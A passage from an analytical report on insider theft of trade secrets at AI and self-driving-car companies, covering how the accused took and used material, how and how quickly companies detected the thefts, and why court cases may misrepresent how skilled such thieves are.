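Thefts that take little skill can still pose a serious risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a single compromised insider could take years of research in minutes, which is plausible given that Levandowski downloaded a whole design server in one day. The paper also says Ding was convicted of theft for China's benefit. That was accurate in July 2026, but the judge overturned that part of the verdict in August.

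### Taking material and using it

The accused showed far more skill in their own fields than in the thefts. Levandowski had helped found Google's self-driving-car project, and Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) called Li an "accomplished" AI researcher. Unlike an ordinary thief, an expert knows which files matter and can build something with them.

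Levandowski made little use of any knowledge of which files on the design server were valuable, since he took all of them. Ding picked out individual documents, though not very selectively, if prosecutors were right that 105 of his 1,255 documents contained trade secrets. Li's interview slides would be a better example of expert selection. xAI says they covered which training recipes had worked best, and someone who had not worked on the model would have struggled to find those in a large body of code and notes.

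How much a thief can build depends on what the thief has stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone with a model's weights can run the model at once, while a stolen method can improve many later models. But a method is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though a thief without these could sell it to an organization that has them. The advantage from a stolen method may also be brief, because other researchers might discover the same method within weeks.

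Ding had the documents and relevant experience, but there is no public evidence that his company ever built the supercomputer he described to investors. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that for months Ding had "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", Bloomberg Government reported. Fondo was arguing for an acquittal, but the evidence largely supports him on this point. Ding was still convicted on the theft charges, which did not require him to have used the documents.

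Uber and OpenAI were much better placed to use stolen material because they had money and many skilled engineers, and OpenAI also had enormous computing power. Those resources could have let them build a good lidar or a better chatbot on their own, so such a product would be weak evidence that they had used someone else's secrets.

Use of a stolen secret is easier to infer when the recipient was a beginner. Beck Reed Riden cites *Applied Biological Laboratories v. Diomics*, where the defendant had no experience in the industry before allegedly obtaining the secrets. That inference does not work against someone like Levandowski, who had spent years developing self-driving cars before he left Google. His expertise made the files more useful to him, but it also gave him an innocent explanation for anything he built later.

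No court in these cases has heard the full evidence and found that a competitor built a product from stolen material. WeRide came closest, but it won by default.

### An AI assistant's warning

Advice from an AI assistant might have led some of the accused to act differently, but an engineer in a lawsuit from outside the AI industry allegedly received such advice and ignored it. Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, made the claims in New York state court in November 2026. According to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, Dorsia alleges that a former senior engineer used a Claude account it was paying for to plan his move to a rival start-up called Rumor. Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, allegedly warned him that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him. No court has tested these claims.

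Technical advice would have changed little at the first three stages of these thefts, because the engineers already had access and most needed only everyday computer knowledge to gather and remove the files.

A warning might have mattered more if it had persuaded someone not to start. But Levandowski, Ding and Li already had reason to know the rules, since all three had signed confidentiality agreements. An assistant could still bluntly state the likely consequences while the person was deciding what to do. Dorsia's former engineer allegedly received such a warning and went ahead anyway. This case can't show how often such warnings work, because an engineer who follows the advice gives the employer nothing to sue over.

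Advice could have made more difference at the concealment stage. After coming under suspicion, several of the accused made their position worse by deleting material or signing statements that investigators say were false. An AI assistant that refused to help with this and suggested calling a lawyer might have spared them some of the consequences, while one with weaker safeguards might have given them knowledge about concealment that they lacked. Alfozan's is the only case in the table in which prosecutors allege that a chatbot helped with the preparations, and they cite his questions to it as evidence against him.

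AI assistants could also help people use what was stolen, by explaining unfamiliar code or doing some of the engineering that a small company cannot afford. That would make a stolen method useful to more people than Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' condition about engineering talent suggests. No public evidence shows that this happened in any of these cases, and it would not have given Ding the tens of thousands of AI chips he described in his pitch to investors.

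## How the thefts were detected, and how long it took

A theft that takes little skill can still go unnoticed for a long time. xAI says it found Li's copying after 17 days, but Google took about 19 months to find Ding's main uploads. Both companies had the transfers in their logs, but someone at xAI had a reason to look at the employee's records sooner.

### Trigger and reconstruction

The evidence that first makes a company suspect someone is often different from the evidence that shows what that person took. For example, when an engineer resigns without saying where he is going, his manager may ask security staff to check whether he copied any files.

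The detection lag therefore depends on which event counts as the discovery. Ding made his first upload on May 21, 2022. Google's staff noticed an upload he made 560 days later, on December 2, 2023. They may have taken a few more days to notice it, since the U.S. Department of Justice dates only the interview that followed, on December 8. That upload went to a different account from the earlier ones, which Google did not find until December 29, 587 days after the first. The detection lag is 560 days, because Google first suspected Ding in early December, but 587 days is a better measure of how long Google's secrets were outside the company before it knew.

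Google's lawyers were discussing Levandowski's download of the design server by October 5, 2016, 299 days after it happened. Google had investigated because of resignations that worried its managers in July, about nine months after his first known downloads from Google Drive. It already suspected Levandowski when the misdirected "OTTO FILES" email of December 13, sent 368 days after the server download, gave Waymo a reason to suspect Uber.

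OpenAI found the hidden recorder about two days after someone installed it, but could not tell from the device who owned it. By October 5, a camera had allegedly filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, so the company had a suspect within about a week. Prosecutors later said investigators had found dozens of recordings. If some of those date from before September 28, detection took longer.

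### Four kinds of trigger

Four kinds of events led to detection in these cases: an automated alert or security review, a person noticing something, an event outside the company, and a check prompted by a resignation.

A lawsuit against a company can also lead it to discover a suspected theft. In October 2026 OpenAI told a court that a former employee had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. He had joined from Apple and returned there after six months. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026), OpenAI learned of the alleged transfers from a forensic investigation that arose from Apple's trade-secret suit against it. He allegedly sent some of the files on June 2, his last day at OpenAI. Apple replied that it had been unable to find any confidential OpenAI information. The court has made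 no findings on either statement.

| Person | First known taking | Trigger | Detection lag | Main basis of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski | October 2015 | Resignations: a run of departures to Otto, by July 2016 | About 9 months | Google's logs, then a forensic report on his own devices |
| Linwei Ding | May 21, 2022 | Alert or review: upload of December 2, 2023 | 560 days; 587 to the main uploads, after an outside tip about his pitch in Beijing | Network and laptop logs, cameras, his cloud accounts |
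| Xuechen Li (alleged) | July 25, 2025 | Alert or review: check of security logs, August 11 | 17 days | The same logs, his statement, partial access to his devices |
| Xiaolang Zhang | April 28, 2018 | Resignation: meeting with his supervisor, April 30 | 2 days; at least 4 weeks if he took the hardware before his leave, as he said | Database logs, badge records, cameras, his wife's laptop |
| Weibao Wang (alleged) | August 2016 | Not stated; probably Zhang's resignation | About 21 months | Database logs, devices from his home |
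| Jizhong Chen (alleged) | January 11, 2019, for the photographs | Person: a colleague saw him | Same day; the date of the file copying is not known | His computer and hard drive |
| Guangzhi Cao | March 2018 | Resignation: January 3, 2019 | At least 9 months | Apparently his work laptop |
| Kun Huang | August 7, 2018 | Outside event: press reports and AllRide's video, by October 22 | Up to 76 days | Download records, laptops, a USB drive |
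| Abdulrahman Alfozan (alleged) | About September 28, 2026 | Alert or review: sweep of the room, September 30 | About 2 days to the device, up to 7 to a suspect | Cameras, chatbot and office-tool records, a second recorder |
| Samaneh Ghandali (alleged) | August 2021 | Not stated; July 2023 | Almost 2 years | Google's logs, a phone and laptops |
| Former OpenAI employee (alleged) | June 2, 2026, or earlier | Outside event: Apple's lawsuit | Up to 134 days from June 2 | Forensic investigation |

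Huang's case is the hardest to classify. A colleague reported him in the summer of 2018 for trying to recruit people, but WeRide began to worry about its code only when it saw what his new company was doing.

*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's technical surveillance countermeasures team, which looks for hidden devices, found the recorder in the Alfozan case during a sweep of the conference room. OpenAI has not said whether the sweep was routine or the team already suspected something, so Alfozan's entry also needs some caution.

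Detection began with an alert or security review for three of the eleven people, and possibly for Ghandali. It began with a resignation for Levandowski, Zhang and Cao, and probably for Wang, whose records Apple reviewed after Zhang resigned. Chen is the only one a colleague saw taking material.

The lags depended partly on how long before leaving each man began copying, so they don't show which companies watched their files best. Zhang's burst of downloads began two days before he resigned, so a check prompted by his resignation would come soon after they started. The same kind of check came at least nine months after Cao began backing up code, because he started long before he left. Apple's lag was short for Zhang and long for Wang, though both cases involved the same project's databases and the two men left about two weeks apart.

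Each lag is also a minimum, because it is measured from the earliest theft that investigators found. A longer search or older logs might reveal an earlier one.

### Why the logs did not raise the alarm

In most of these cases, once someone looked, the company's own records showed what had happened. Google found the rest of Ding's uploads within about a day of the tip, and Apple took only slightly longer to see what Zhang had downloaded. But the first suspicion clearly came from logs only in the cases of Li and Ding, and the alert about Ding concerned different files from the ones that led to the charges.

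These thefts were hard to detect mainly because the accused had permission to open what they took. Channel Insider's *IP Thieves An Insider Job* reports that 75 percent of insider thieves stole material they were authorized to access. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) examined 50 thefts of intellectual property, which includes trade secrets, and found that 62 percent happened on the employer's premises and almost half during normal business hours. The true share during business hours may be higher, since the time was unknown in 36 percent of cases. Rules that flag unauthorized users, attempts to open locked folders or late-night logins would miss much of this theft.

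Large transfers can also look like ordinary work. Zbrozek, who designed Google's hardware server, saw nothing odd in Levandowski's 14,000 files because engineers routinely copied the whole server. Ding's uploads, 1,255 documents over 346 days, were a small fraction of the activity Google recorded. If the company's software logged six million uploads and downloads a day throughout that period, and each document counted as one event, his uploads made up about one event in every 1.7 million.

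Some of the activity was unusual for the person involved. On the two days before he resigned, Zhang's daily database activity was about 300 times his average for the nine months through March 2018. Huang's large downloads also became more frequent while he was considering other jobs. A program could have flagged either change. But an engineer who joins a new project or prepares for a deadline may produce a similar jump, so someone has to investigate the cause.

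*Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) assumes that a company can log everything its employees do at relatively little cost but cannot practically review everyone's logs closely all the time. If so, even a company with excellent logs may depend on a resignation or a tip to know whose logs to review.

Companies also tend to judge each alert by itself. Google treated Ding's 66 files as a possible sign that he was about to leave, and closed the case without searching his earlier activity. A year before Google caught Samaneh Ghandali, it had caught her sister Soroor copying files to a USB drive. Prosecutors say both sisters sent files to the same messaging service at some point, and Google's system logged transfers to it. It is not publicly known whether Google checked Samaneh's transfers after catching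 Soroor. Reviewing transfers to a service that an employer already logs is a much smaller step than treating every relative of a suspect as a suspect, which would be unreasonable.

Alfozan's alleged preparations show how harmless a single query can look. About six weeks before the questions about building a recorder, he allegedly asked an internal OpenAI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. Many employees book rooms for visitors, so an alert on every such question would be useless, and these queries became incriminating only once they could be connected to a recorder. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports that OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about whether the queries had alerted it before it found the device.

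The companies could not fully reconstruct what had happened. Google could not tell from its logs where Levandowski's files went after he attached a storage device to his laptop, and xAI could not open the account to which Li had allegedly uploaded its files. In the recorder case, OpenAI had no log of a file transfer and no camera in the room when someone installed the device. Cameras elsewhere in the building recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, according to Gioino, or on about half a dozen occasions, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI also said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and work out who had planted it. It could not recover or decrypt any of the files on the memory card, so it could not learn from the card what had been recorded.

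### The weeks before an employee leaves

The best-known research on when insiders steal comes from CERT, a computer-security program at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected cases of insider crime since 2001. Moore and colleagues report that in 48 of CERT's intellectual property theft cases, more than half of the insiders took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. Silicon UK reported that, based on this pattern, Dawn Cappelli of CERT advised companies to check what employees who resign had copied to removable media and emailed in the previous 30 days.

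Moore and colleagues tried to work out how far back such a check should go. Their database held 93 thefts of intellectual property. They used the 26 in which the insider took the material before leaving, the employer discovered the theft only after the insider left, and the records dated both the last theft and the departure to within a day. They fitted a curve to the number of days between those two dates.

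The best match was a geometric distribution. Counting back from the day of departure, it gives each day a chance of about 2 percent of being the day of the last theft, provided there was no later one. The share of last thefts that fall within *n* days of departure is then

1 − (1 − 0.02049)ⁿ

By the formula, a 60-day review covers about 71 percent of last thefts, close to the 70 percent that the researchers got by simulating 1,000 sets of cases from the curve. A three-week review covers roughly a third. The formula reaches 93 percent at about 130 days, and each further day of review adds very little.

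These percentages are rough because the curve did not fit the 26 cases well. If the curve were correct, a statistical test would find a mismatch that large less than 2 percent of the time. Moore and colleagues used it anyway because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried and gave cautious estimates. For a 30-day window, the formula gives 46 percent, somewhat lower than the share they reported for the 48 cases, which was more than half.

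The researchers also wrote that a two-month review could catch about 70 percent of thieves. Their data can't support that claim, because the study measured whether a theft took place in that window, not whether a reviewer would have recognized it. They left how to tell theft from legitimate work for later research, and Google's engineers had trouble making that distinction with Levandowski's download.

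The cases at AI and self-driving-car companies nevertheless fit the timing fairly well. Li allegedly copied files a week before his last day, and Huang copied files six days before he left. Levandowski downloaded files from the design server about six weeks before he resigned, and the weekly status document about two weeks before.

Ding's case only partly fits the CERT study's pattern. His last upload to the first account came 248 days before his planned last day at Google, so a review of his final 60 days would have missed everything that led to the charges. It would have covered the December 2 upload, but Google had already noticed that one. Wang's alleged copying in 2016 and most of Cao's backups also fall outside the 60-day window. The CERT study dates the last theft, which helps identify a thief but doesn't show when the thefts began. A company that finds something in an employee's final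 two months still has to search the earlier records.

CERT's cases are also old, and the ways insiders take data have changed. In the 50 cases that Hanley and colleagues studied, insiders used work email and removable media most often (30 percent each), followed by remote network access (28 percent). Cloud accounts play a much larger part in the cases against Ding, Li and Cao. Hanley and colleagues also chose cases that were likely to have left technical traces, so their sample can't show how often insiders use methods that leave few, such as photographing a screen.

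BetaNews' *12 percent of employees take IP with them when leaving a job* (2022) reports a more recent estimate from DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats. The estimate draws on hundreds of investigations. Employees whom a company investigates are probably not typical, so the true share may well be lower. Even if it were only a few percent, a large company that checked everyone who left would regularly find something and have to decide which cases were serious.

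### Which responses limited the harm

The most useful responses put the copies out of the person's reach or kept the person away from work where the copies would help.

Apple cut off Zhang's access on the day he resigned, and two days later it had the hardware he had taken and his wife's laptop. Ding still had his work laptop the morning after Google suspended his network access, and the FBI searched his home only one day before his flight to Beijing. When agents searched his cloud accounts a week later, he had had the first files for over 19 months, so the searches could stop future use but not undo anything he had already done with them.

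Agents searched Weibao Wang's home on June 27, 2018, and seized devices. They found what prosecutors say was the project's entire source code. Wang was still free to leave, and he flew to China that night.

xAI says that after it emailed Li a letter demanding its files back, he changed the password to the account that held them. By sending the letter, xAI notified Li of his obligations, but it also revealed, before the company or investigators had secured the account, that it knew about the transfer. xAI waited more than two weeks to sue, partly because Li appeared to be cooperating.

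The restraining order that Judge Lin signed on September 2 probably helped xAI more, because it kept Li away from generative AI work at a competitor. She signed it 22 days after xAI found the copying. Waymo sued about seven months after Google's managers became worried about the departures to Otto, and Levandowski had been working for Uber since the previous summer.

In the WeRide case, AllRide kept deleting email after the injunction, and Huang altered source code on the laptop he was about to hand over. The injunction still helped WeRide, because the judge counted this conduct against the defendants when he ended the case in WeRide's favor.

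OpenAI had to balance limiting the harm against gathering evidence. Forlini reports that between September 30 and October 9, OpenAI restricted Alfozan's access to its systems and parts of the office, put him on leave and took his company equipment, while coordinating the timing of his dismissal with the FBI. He still got into the conference room on October 5, which Forlini calls a "continued breakdown in security". That may be too harsh, because OpenAI had already removed the recorder and put a camera in the room, and the footage of him looking behind the television became some of the strongest evidence in the case. It isn't clear from the public accounts which restrictions were in force that day.

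Signed statements protected the companies least. Ding, Soroor Ghandali and Li all signed statements that prosecutors or the company say were false. A false statement can help a company in court later, because it is evidence that the person knew the copying was wrong. But Google closed its first inquiry into Ding after he signed, when a search of its own logs would have shown the earlier uploads.

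## What cases that reached court cannot show

A theft becomes a public case only if someone notices it, traces it to a person, decides to disclose it, and takes it to court. The known cases could therefore have low skill ratings because most insiders who steal use crude methods, or only because crude methods are the ones that get people caught.

### From a theft to a lawsuit

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Schneier's *Insider Threats* (2005) comments on a study of insiders who had attacked their employers' computer systems. He was not impressed that most of them were caught, "since those are the ones that were noticed", and added that disrupting a network is far more noticeable than theft.

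Economists who study these thefts face the same difficulty. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) collected 164 publicly known cases of attempted espionage against American companies, including hacking. They warned that the typical case might look very different, because it may be undetected or known only to a security firm. In more than half of their cases, the victim was one of the three largest public companies in its narrow industry. They took this as a sign that thieves target leading companies, but large companies can also better afford the logs and staff needed to notice a theft.

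A theft is easiest to trace to a person when the thief used their own login, as Levandowski and Ding did. Victims often can't identify the thief. In a survey of about 400 American organizations, described in the CERT Division of the SEI's *2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017), 31 percent said they could not identify who was behind an insider incident, and a quarter said they had too little information for legal action. These figures cover all insider incidents, not only theft of secrets.

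Many companies that identify someone keep the matter private. Proofpoint, which sells security software, reports that 75 percent of participants in a 2014 survey handled insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness*, a study from the American nonprofit MITRE, that victims hesitate to share details because others might exploit their security procedures. Google nearly closed its first inquiry into Ding privately, with a signed statement.

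Companies may also find more thefts by departing employees than by those who stay, because a resignation gives them a reason to check the logs. Most of the accused in the AI and self-driving cases had left by the time they were charged or sued, but most insiders in older prosecutions had not. *The Usual Suspects*, an ASIS article by three criminologists, covers all 102 successful American trade-secret prosecutions from 1996 to 2014. Insiders made up 83 percent of the suspects, and 72 percent of those insiders still worked for the victim when indicted. If checks on departing staff distort the record, they may do so mainly in industries where engineers often move between rivals.

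Owners filed more than 1,500 federal trade-secret lawsuits in 2025, according to LexisNexis. Criminal cases are far rarer. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) found 190 between 1996 and 2020, or about eight a year. The periods differ, but prosecutors clearly take up only a small fraction of the disputes that owners take to court.

### Which thefts prosecutors take up

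Under the policy in the US Department of Justice's *Economic Espionage*, the criminal law does not cover every theft for which an owner could sue. Prosecutors deciding whether to bring charges should consider the scope of the crime, including any evidence that a foreign government was involved, the economic injury, the type of secret, how well a civil suit would work, and whether a prosecution would deter others. A charge of economic espionage also needs approval from the head or acting head of the department's National Security Division. For theft of trade secrets, the policy only urges prosecutors to consult specialists.

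In a commentary published with Kim's study, Carol Lam, a former U.S. attorney in San Diego, wrote that prosecutors have many more potential cases than they can bring, so ideally they pick the ones that are most significant and strong on the facts and the law. This probably favors cases against clumsy thieves, whose lies and wiped laptops become evidence of intent.

The court record may also overrepresent cases with a foreign connection. *Ex-Google Engineer Unlikely To Beat AI Trade Secrets Charges* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that on April 8, 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country. He still indicated that he would probably let the espionage charges proceed. At trial, Ding's lawyer told jurors that prosecutors and Google had decided to target her client and turn the company's employee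 rules into criminal laws, Bloomberg Government reported. Chhabria later threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft.

Chhabria was only giving his impression, and judges don't see the cases that prosecutors decline. But a former prosecutor's estimate supports him. Benjamin Wagner, once the U.S. attorney in Sacramento, said in 2018 that a case involving only private parties still had about a 50 percent chance of being filed, up from 20 percent, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *3 Trends in Criminal Trade Secret Prosecution*. Prosecutors had traditionally not wanted one company to use them against another.

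Federal prosecutors do bring purely domestic cases. In June 2018 they charged six people who had allegedly kept trade secrets belonging to Jawbone, a maker of fitness trackers, after moving to its rival Fitbit. The Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation of Uber after the judge in Waymo's civil suit referred the matter to prosecutors, who later charged Levandowski. But of the seven federal prosecutions at AI and self-driving companies, only Levandowski's involved no allegation of a foreign employer, government or destination. That fits Chhabria's suspicion, but another possible explanation is that Chinese car companies were hiring many of the engineers concerned.

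Figures on which countries are involved are hard to interpret for the same reason. Kim found that 46 percent of defendants allegedly stole for someone in China and 42 percent for someone in the United States. In December 2018 the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said that more than two-thirds of the Justice Department's trade-secret theft cases were connected to China. His figure is probably higher because "connected" is a looser test than "for the benefit of", and because Kim's data go back to 1996, when fewer cases involved China. Neither figure shows how many thefts prosecutors considered but declined to prosecute.

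Case outcomes offer an indirect test of whether prosecutors demanded equally strong evidence against everyone. If they did, similar shares of each ethnic group should be convicted. Kim found that 26 percent of defendants with Asian names escaped conviction or were convicted only of offenses such as false statements, compared with 11 percent of those with Western names. This suggests that prosecutors accepted weaker evidence against the first group. The test is imperfect because charges can fail for reasons unrelated to how strong they were at first, and because Kim had to infer ethnicity from names. Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, rejects Kim's method and argues that nationality, not ethnicity, explains the pattern. That would change the objection to the prosecutions, but people with foreign connections would still be overrepresented among the cases.

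Kim found that the Justice Department issued press releases for 80 percent of defendants with Asian names and 51 percent of those with Western names. Anyone who learns of cases from press releases will therefore overestimate how often the accused are Asian.

Congress is considering amendments to the legal wording that has frustrated prosecutors in economic espionage cases (Ritti, 2026, *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions*). If the amendments make the charge easier to prove, the number of espionage cases could rise without any increase in espionage.

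Prosecutors' preference for cases with foreign connections mostly affects who appears in court. It affects the apparent skill of thieves only if those with foreign connections are more or less skilled than others, and no public data show that they are.

### The effect of selection, in invented numbers

Skilled thefts could be much rarer among court cases than among all thefts. Suppose, using invented figures, that insiders commit 1,000 thefts, 20 percent of them skilled, and that 5 percent of skilled thefts and 50 percent of crude ones reach court. Courts would then see 10 skilled thefts and 400 crude ones, so only about 2 percent of the cases would involve skilled theft.

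| Invented example | Skilled | Crude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thefts | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Thefts that reach court | 10 | 400 | 410 |
| Thefts that never reach court | 190 | 400 | 590 |

Skilled thefts make up 10 of the 410 court cases, or 2.4 percent, although they are a fifth of all thefts. A random sample of ten court cases would contain no skilled thefts almost four times in five. If skilled and crude thefts were equally likely to reach court, that would happen only about one time in nine. Ten crude cases would then be fairly good evidence against a 20 percent share of skilled thefts, but they are almost worthless as evidence when skilled thefts are this much less likely to reach court.

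None of the ten cases in the skill ratings clearly involved specialist security knowledge. If *p* is the share of skilled thefts among all court cases, the chance of seeing none in ten is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.26, so the 95 percent upper bound on the share is about 26 percent.

At the upper bound, 26 skilled thefts reach court for every 74 crude ones. If a crude theft is ten times as likely as a skilled one to reach court, as assumed earlier, correcting for this gives 260 skilled thefts for every 74 crude ones. The upper bound on the skilled share of all thefts is then 78 percent. If a crude theft is only twice as likely to reach court, the bound is 41 percent.

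The 78 percent figure is an upper limit on the share of thefts that were skilled, not an estimate of it. The ten cases are equally consistent with no skilled thefts, so under these assumptions the true share could be anywhere from zero to 78 percent.

The calculation also makes generous assumptions. It treats the ten cases as a random, independent sample of court cases, but they are well-known cases from two related industries, and three come from the same Apple project. It assumes that every theft is either skilled or crude and that the ratings are right. If Alfozan's alleged recorder counts as skilled, the upper bound on the skilled share rises from 26 to 39 percent of court cases and from 78 to 87 percent of all thefts. The tenfold difference is a guess, and the true difference could be smaller, because a company or prosecutor might pursue an unusually skilled theft more eagerly once it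 was found.

### Why crude methods may be enough

There is a good argument that the court cases are fairly typical. An engineer who can already open a file gains little from learning to break into the server that holds it. Caputo and colleagues point out that traditional security tools mostly look for rule-breaking, so an attempted break-in could even increase the risk of being caught.

Crude thefts also went unnoticed for a long time in several of the known cases, including Ding's and, if prosecutors are right, Samaneh Ghandali's. Others like them have probably never come to light, and they may make up most of the thefts nobody hears about. Even in the invented example, 400 of the 590 thefts that never reach court, or about two-thirds, are crude.

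The ASIS article, which draws on cases in other industries, also describes most of the thefts as simple. In one, a bartender in the corporate dining room at MasterCard's headquarters collected confidential binders and discs and offered them to Visa, which reported him to the FBI. But the article covers only successful prosecutions, so it would leave out any more skillful thieves who escaped. It also infers from the small number of prosecutions that many thefts go undetected, although private settlements and prosecutors' reluctance to bring cases would also keep that number small.

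Avoiding detection may depend more on caution than on computer skill. In *Insider Threat Study*, Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues examined fraud in American financial companies and found that criminals who worked "low and slow" did more damage and escaped detection longer. Working patiently would score 0 on the skill scale, as would remembering a training method and using it at the next job, which leaves no log. Thieves who were never caught could therefore differ greatly from those in court without being better with computers.

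The argument is weakest for model weights, because ordinary access may not be enough to copy them and a successful thief might need technical skill. The known cases can't show how often such thefts happen.

### Evidence from outside the courts

Company surveys can capture thefts that never became court cases, but their results depend heavily on the questions asked. *Nine percent of businesses fall victim to espionage* (Glitz, Kohaut and Möller, 2025) reported that 8.9 percent of German businesses had a confirmed espionage attack and 12 percent had a confirmed or suspected one. In a 2024 survey by Bitkom, a German digital-industry association, 81 percent of industrial companies reported data theft, industrial espionage or sabotage within a year. RFBerlin's *Nine percent of businesses in Germany fell victim to espionage* attributes much of the gap to Bitkom's broader question and its exclusion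 of the smallest firms.

If companies answer honestly, surveys can reveal thefts they haven't made public, but not thefts that nobody noticed. A survey that asked how each theft was carried out could also show whether the thefts companies keep quiet took more skill than those they take to court.

Court cases can also be compared with breaches that became public late, such as one at OpenAI. Early in 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from an employee discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. Executives told staff that April. They did not tell the public, because no customer or partner information had been stolen, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024,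 citing two unnamed people. The Star republished the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

The hacker who stole technical information from OpenAI was an outsider, so the incident is not evidence of how skilled insiders are. It does show that a leading AI company can know about such a theft for more than a year without a public case. OpenAI stayed silent partly because the hacker appeared to have no foreign connection, which shows that a suspected connection can influence disclosure even before a prosecutor is involved.

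Experiments come closest to solving the problem, because researchers know about every "theft" in advance. Caputo and colleagues gave 61 MITRE employees monitored laptops and up to ten hours over a week to research a topic. The researchers told some employees to imagine collecting inside information for a new employer, and the others to imagine working toward a promotion. The pretend thieves delivered an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for the others, and tended to keep whole documents instead of summarizing them. They also showed some signs of trying to avoid monitoring.

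The role-players were not a sample of people who had been caught, yet their "grab and go" approach resembles Levandowski's download of an entire server. This is limited support for the view that crude methods are typical, because the role-players faced no risk of prison and had only a week, while Ding had almost a year.

In 2021, MITRE ran a larger experiment that asked 150 employees to find sensitive information on a live company network and send it out. One group had a legitimate reason, another was told to act for a competitor, and a third, made up of cybersecurity experts, had the same malicious task. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) reports that data loss prevention and software that looks for unusual activity were "not helpful" for detecting insider risk. If that holds elsewhere, even unskilled insiders have a good chance of escaping notice, which weakens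 the case for a tenfold difference.

MITRE's two-page summary doesn't compare how often the experts and the other pretend thieves would have been caught. That comparison would replace the calculation's most important guess, at least for the step of noticing a theft. If the experts escaped detection far more often, the court cases would probably understate how much skill insiders use. If both groups escaped detection about equally often, insiders would have little reason to use more than crude methods.
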